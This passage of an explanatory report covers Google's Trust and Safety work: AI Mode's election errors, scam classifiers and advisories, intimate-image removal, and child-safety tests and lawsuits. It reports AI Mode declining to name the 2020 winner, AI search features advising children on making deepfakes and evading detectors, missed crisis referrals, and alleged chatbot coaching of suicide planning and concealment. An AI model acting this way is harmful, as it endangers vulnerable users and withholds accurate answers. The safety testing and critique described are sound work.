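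In October, *Washington Post* reporters asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. AI Mode was among the three chatbots that gave the wrong congressional district least often, but Schaul and Duncan (2026) explained in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that these three typically gave no district. When AI Mode did name one for an address in Maryland, it chose the wrong district and listed Steny Hoyer as a candidate there, months after he had announced his retirement. Google told the *Post* that its systems automatically check AI Mode's election claims against trusted data.

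### AI Mode and the winner in 2020

That checking system apparently failed a week before the midterms. On the night of 27 October, users began posting screenshots in which AI Mode did not name the winner of the 2020 presidential election. It named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024, but for 2020 it sent people to the Federal Election Commission's results. Katz (2026) tested both AI Mode and the Gemini app for *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, and the Gemini app identified Biden as the winner.

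Critics now suspected Google of favouring Trump, who still disputes his defeat. Google blamed a "technical gap". Bickerton (2026) reported in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* that the company said it verified answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older elections against historical records. The 2020 election and the 2022 Senate races had fallen between these two categories.

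Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, found that AI Mode was naming Biden again by the evening of 28 October. Her best guess was that the check had broken and that AI Mode refused to answer whenever it could not complete the check. That would fit Google's account, and the trouble with the 2022 Senate races also suggests a fault in the system rather than a decision to avoid offending Trump. But AI Mode had named Biden for users who appeared to be in Canada, France, Russia and Taiwan, and Google did not explain the difference. Molloy pointed out that nobody outside the company could verify its explanation.

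## Scams, sexual imagery and the protection of children

Generative AI helps both abusers and Google in the older parts of Trust and Safety's work. A fraudster can use it to write a convincing message in a language they do not speak, or to make a video in which a celebrity appears to recommend a fake investment. Google uses similar models to find such material faster.

### Training classifiers on invented examples

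Classifiers learn from examples, but few exist for a new kind of abuse. In her 2024 Paris keynote, Richardson said Google uses a large language model, the kind of system behind Gemini, to generate more. After an analyst notices something new, the model writes thousands of variations on it. Google trains a classifier on those variations, then automatically routes what the classifier finds to its enforcement teams.

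If an analyst notices text messages in which scammers demand a small road toll, a language model can rewrite them in other languages and with different roads and sums. A classifier trained on these variations may then recognise a version that no victim has reported yet.

Richardson said Google aimed to build such a model in days "instead of weeks or months". Her examples were Russian disinformation about the invasion of Ukraine and the sale of counterfeit goods. These models were prototypes that Google was "still testing" for accuracy, and she gave no error rates. She also said that in a single quarter Google had doubled the number of languages its on-device safety classifiers covered.

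The examples come from one analyst's hunch and one model's imitation of a scammer, so they may not cover what real scammers do. The classifier may also learn to flag honest messages, such as a genuine toll reminder, and a faster process gives staff less time to notice these errors.

Google has since put language models into everyday use against scams. By May 2025 its Chrome browser was using Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the user's device, to detect dangerous sites, including fake customer-support pages, and Google Messages was warning users about suspicious texts. That November Google announced extra protection against parcel scams for owners of recent Pixel phones who opt in. Google doesn't explain in its posts on these tools how it trained them, so the posts are not evidence that the method in the keynote got past the prototype stage. Greening (2025) praised Google's defences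 in *From Search to Messaging*, but he works for the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a Google partner, so his article is not an independent check.

### The scam advisories

Google began publishing regular advisories on fraud in November 2024. In the first, *A new way we’re helping others track frauds and scams online*, Richardson (2024) described five trends, starting with deepfakes of public figures. The others were cryptocurrency schemes, copies of real apps and websites, scams built around events such as that April's solar eclipse, and cloaking, in which a scammer shows Google's reviewers a harmless page and sends users to a different one.

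Karen Courington, a vice president in Trust and Safety, signed the second advisory in May 2025. *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* (Courington, 2025) covered fake customer support, malware spread through advertising, fake travel sites, and texts about parcels and tolls. Criminals were using ready-made "phishing kits" to imitate well-known brands almost instantly. They sent toll demands first to Europe and then westward across the United States as the day went on, sometimes to people in states with no toll roads.

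Richardson signed the third advisory in November 2025. By then, scammers were luring people with fake versions of popular AI services that stole passwords or installed malware, according to *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* (Richardson, 2025). Others advertised fake jobs, flooded businesses with one-star reviews and demanded money to stop, or charged fraud victims a fee to recover what they had lost.

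The June 2026 edition, Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, focused more on attacks against particular defences. Some attackers imitate a real login page and capture both the password and the session cookie, the small file that keeps a user logged in. This lets them get past two-step verification. Others submit a harmless app for review and add malware in a later update. Trust and Safety responded by looking for "dormant" permissions in apps and improving its checks on what apps do after installation.

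All four advisories cover impersonation, and scammers were already using cloaking to evade review in 2024, so the scams changed less than the new headings suggest. The advisories also don't report how often each scam occurred. A new entry may mean that a scam was spreading, or only that analysts had noticed it.

In 2024 Google told readers to look for unnatural faces in videos, and in May 2025 it told them to look for bad grammar in texts. Generative AI makes both signs less reliable. Advice that doesn't depend on spotting a fake, such as going directly to a company's official site, stays useful longer.

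### The signal exchange and Storey's figures

In an interview with EnterpriseAM, *How Google keeps AI in check in the age of deepfakes* (11 November 2025), Amanda Storey said scams were hard to stop because each company "only sees a slice of the user journey". A victim may see an advertisement on Google, talk to the scammer on another company's messaging app and pay through a bank.

In October 2024 Google and GASA launched the Global Signal Exchange, a shared clearing house for signs of scams. If a bank reports the address of a fake investment site, for example, Google can check whether anyone is advertising it. Storey said the exchange had 300 partners, with law enforcement and governments also taking part, and had shared about 500 million signals. Those numbers don't measure how many signals were accurate or led anyone to stop a scam. Accuracy matters because a false signal could get an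 honest business blocked in several places at once.

Storey also gave some figures for Google's own work:

- Google spends about $1 billion a year on trust and safety. She introduced this with "I think" and gave no breakdown, so it is a rough guide to scale and no guide to spending on AI.
- In 2024 Google removed 450 million ads and suspended 5 million advertiser accounts for scams. About 700,000 accounts were suspended over celebrity scam ads. One gang can open many accounts, so this is not a count of scammers.
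- User reports of celebrity scam ads fell by 90 per cent, which she took as a sign that Google's tools were working.

The fall in reports is the most useful of these because it concerns what users experienced. The suspensions probably contributed to it. But Storey did not give the starting number or the period, and reports can also fall because scammers move to other platforms or because their fakes become too good for users to recognise. Google could settle the question by regularly checking a random sample of ads and publishing the share that were scams.

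In *How can technology help protect older adults online?* (Richardson and Stokes, 2024), a discussion of fraud for Google's public policy site, Richardson said Gmail could block 99.9 per cent of scams. Google reported more than 100 million phishing emails a day in 2020. At that volume, missing one in a thousand would still let through about 100,000 a day.

### Old abuse or new?

Storey argued that AI was making traditional abuse worse without causing "a dramatic increase of new examples". The outside evidence on fraud mostly supports her. Kathy Stokes, who directs fraud prevention at AARP, the American organisation for older people, told Richardson that criminals use AI to adopt a community's dialect when they pose as a grandchild in trouble, and to fake live video calls in romance scams. Both kinds of fraud existed before generative AI.

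Fraud is an old crime, but it can become much more dangerous when it is easy to commit. Stokes compared AI's effect on fraud to the Industrial Revolution. Whether she was right cannot be judged from the loss figures. Courington cited a 25 per cent annual rise in fraud losses reported to the US Federal Trade Commission, but that figure does not separate AI scams from others. Many victims also never report their losses. The commission estimated that American losses in 2023 could have been as high as $158.3 billion, against $10.3 billion reported.

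Storey's description fits sexual imagery less well, because AI can produce a fake from an ordinary photograph, whereas an offender once needed a real intimate picture or some skill at editing. It fits chatbots least well, because when a chatbot encourages a distressed child, the harmful words come from Google's own product and there may be no offender for Trust and Safety to find.

### Sexual images made or shared without consent

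Google bans non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated fakes, on all its services. Its Prohibited Use Policy also forbids using Google's AI to make such imagery. Storey said Google had made other companies' tools for creating it much harder to reach through Search and the Play app store. She did not say how many apps or sites Google had removed.

Victims can ask Google to remove such images from Search. According to SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, Google then looks for duplicates and tries to filter explicit results from similar searches about the same person. This spares victims from having to report every copy. Google built these measures for real images and later extended them to fakes.

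Google also planned to find some images before victims reported them to the company. In September 2025, it announced in *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* that it would start using hashes from StopNCII.org within months. A hash is a digital fingerprint that an adult creates from a private image, which lets Google look for matches. The system is much less useful against deepfakes, because a victim cannot hash a fake she has never seen and an offender can quickly generate another.

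PPC Land's *Google just made removing your explicit images from search way easier* pointed out that a successful request removes a link from Search but leaves the image on the website that hosts it, so the victim must still pursue the site's operator. Amnesty International's campaign page *Google* called the reporting system hard to navigate, inconsistent and slow, but the page is undated and Google may have fixed some of these problems since.

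In July 2026, Common Sense Media published *Google Search*, a risk assessment for which researchers used accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. After a series of searches about sexual extortion and intimate fakes, Google's AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, both gave step-by-step advice on making deepfakes and ranked software for making them. They did this more consistently when the tester mentioned a school project. Both also explained how to evade deepfake detectors. When testers posed as victims, AI Overviews often returned only links.

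The advice was about deepfakes in general, and the assessment does not show that the recommended tools would make sexual images. Still, the advice is hard to reconcile with Storey's account of Search, because Google's AI answers were recommending deepfake software to children while the company had tried to keep users away from harmful tools in its ordinary results.

### Safeguards for under-18s

Google has long given minors stricter default settings. EnterpriseAM quoted Storey on two of them, private YouTube settings and disabled location history. She said child-safety experts in Trust and Safety also red-team AI products before launch. They write prompts as a child would and recreate situations in which adults typically abuse children. If a young user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot has to recognise this and offer real-world sources of help.

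A parent must switch on the Gemini app for a child under 13, and parents and schools can block it. Google applies different model policies to under-13s and teenagers. Common Sense Media found that Gemini refers users who disclose a crisis to human support and stops some harmful conversations. The organization still rated the versions for under-13s, teenagers and schools "High Risk", and rated Gemini "Unacceptable" as a source of mental health support.

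Search had fewer protections. SafeSearch, which is on by default for minors, mainly filters explicit material. The AI features gave an 11-year-old much the same answers as a 15-year-old. Common Sense ran 2,624 tests between May and July 2026. For each feature, 214 prompts clearly called for a crisis line or medical referral. The table gives the share of answers that provided one, overall and for particular subjects.

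| Subject | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts that called for a referral | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% when explicit, about 50% when indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |

Some of the wrong answers were worse than no answer. One tester wrote that they would not need their Gmail account after they were gone, and asked how their mother could get into it. AI Overviews gave instructions for setting up her access. Both features sometimes recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had closed in 2023.

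AI Mode scored above Common Sense's 95 per cent threshold on suicidal thoughts, which suggests that Google already had a better safeguard it could have extended to AI Overviews. Both features also did well when testers expressed romantic feelings for them. Their replies made clear that testers were talking to AI and encouraged lonely users to seek human company.

Google disputed the findings. A spokesperson told Axios (*Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*, 2026) that the researchers had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" that did not reflect real use. Google also said it could not reproduce the results and that Search showed crisis hotlines when relevant. But Common Sense reported that Google had told it about changes to address some of the prompts.

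Google has a point about real use, because the study did not measure how often children receive harmful answers, as eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* noted. But a safety test has to include rare and indirect statements, because distressed children may not express themselves plainly. Common Sense's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which have an interest in Google's reputation. Common Sense says its funders have no part in testing, and it has also criticised ChatGPT and Claude.

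### Siegel's off switch

Tom Siegel, who founded Trust and Safety, joined Common Sense's youth AI institute in September 2026. He told Reuters that AI's effect on children had created "a really terrible situation", Claims Journal reported. He called for AI development to slow down and said it was unrealistic to expect the industry to solve the problem without outside help. The risks he listed were suicide, psychosis and "cognitive offloading", in which people lose critical thinking by leaving it to AI.

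He proposed that Google let users turn off AI Overviews and AI Mode, just as they can already filter out sexually explicit results. Reuters paraphrased him as saying the company could do this "easily". Google replied that parents could turn off a child's access to Search entirely, and called the AI features "an incredibly useful way for kids and teens to learn".

That reply did not address Siegel's proposal to remove the AI and keep the search engine. Siegel left Google in 2019 and has no evident inside knowledge of its current systems, but other evidence suggests that his proposal is feasible. Google already returns only links for some sensitive queries, removed AI summaries from many election searches in early 2026, and lets users choose a view that shows only web links. Turning the AI off reliably for every child's account would take more work, but Google has not publicly shown that it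 is impractical.

Siegel also wants independent safety standards modelled on car crash tests. Storey took a different view of regulation in 2025, when she objected to governments treating AI like a medical device and regulating the technology instead of its uses. Regulating uses suits cases where a scammer misuses a general tool, but is less suited to cases where a child asks an ordinary question and gets a dangerous answer, because there the product itself needs testing.

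In August 2026 Google made Gemini available to pupils of all ages in its Classroom software. The feature was on by default in schools that had already enabled Gemini. Google said it had announced the plan in June and that administrators could turn the feature off, but Education Week (2026) reported that an Ohio principal had learned of it from a news story.

On 3 November Google changed course. It would turn off both Gemini and Search for school pupils until administrators enabled them, according to eNCA's *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026), an AFP report. *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) gives the start as early 2027. Schools that refuse the AI will also lose Search, because the two are "deeply integrated", in the words of Google's education chief, Chris Phillips.

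Google said this gave schools "more choice, not less". It does give them a safer default, but schools that refuse AI have to give up a lot. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into schools. The city's school district said it had already disabled AI Mode on pupils' Chromebooks and had asked Google to remove AI Overviews too. The district's experience suggests that at least part of the AI can be separated from Search.

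### Lawsuits

The parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google in the same week. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, but she could still reach AI Mode through Search on her school Chromebook. She began using it heavily in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March, according to *Emma v. Google* (2026), a summary by her lawyers, EdTech Law Center. Her parents allege that AI Mode told her she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress. Monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral", and her parents intervened in time.

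The suit alleges defective design, negligence and failure to warn, among other claims. Google told AFP that it was reviewing the claims and took them "very seriously", as The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reported. The company says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass them.

No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, they show limits in both Google's safeguards and the independent tests. AI Mode provided a referral in 96 per cent of Common Sense's suicide tests, but those tests used single searches or short sessions. A product can offer a crisis line and still do harm over months of conversation, so testers also need to simulate prolonged use.

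In March 2026 Joel Gavalas filed a suit over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. The suit alleges that Gemini drew Jonathan into escalating delusions, including a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport, before he killed himself (O'Brien, 2026). Protections that apply only to minors would not have covered him. In January Google and the chatbot start-up Character.AI had agreed to settle several suits by families of teenagers, so those cases will not produce a court ruling on who was responsible.
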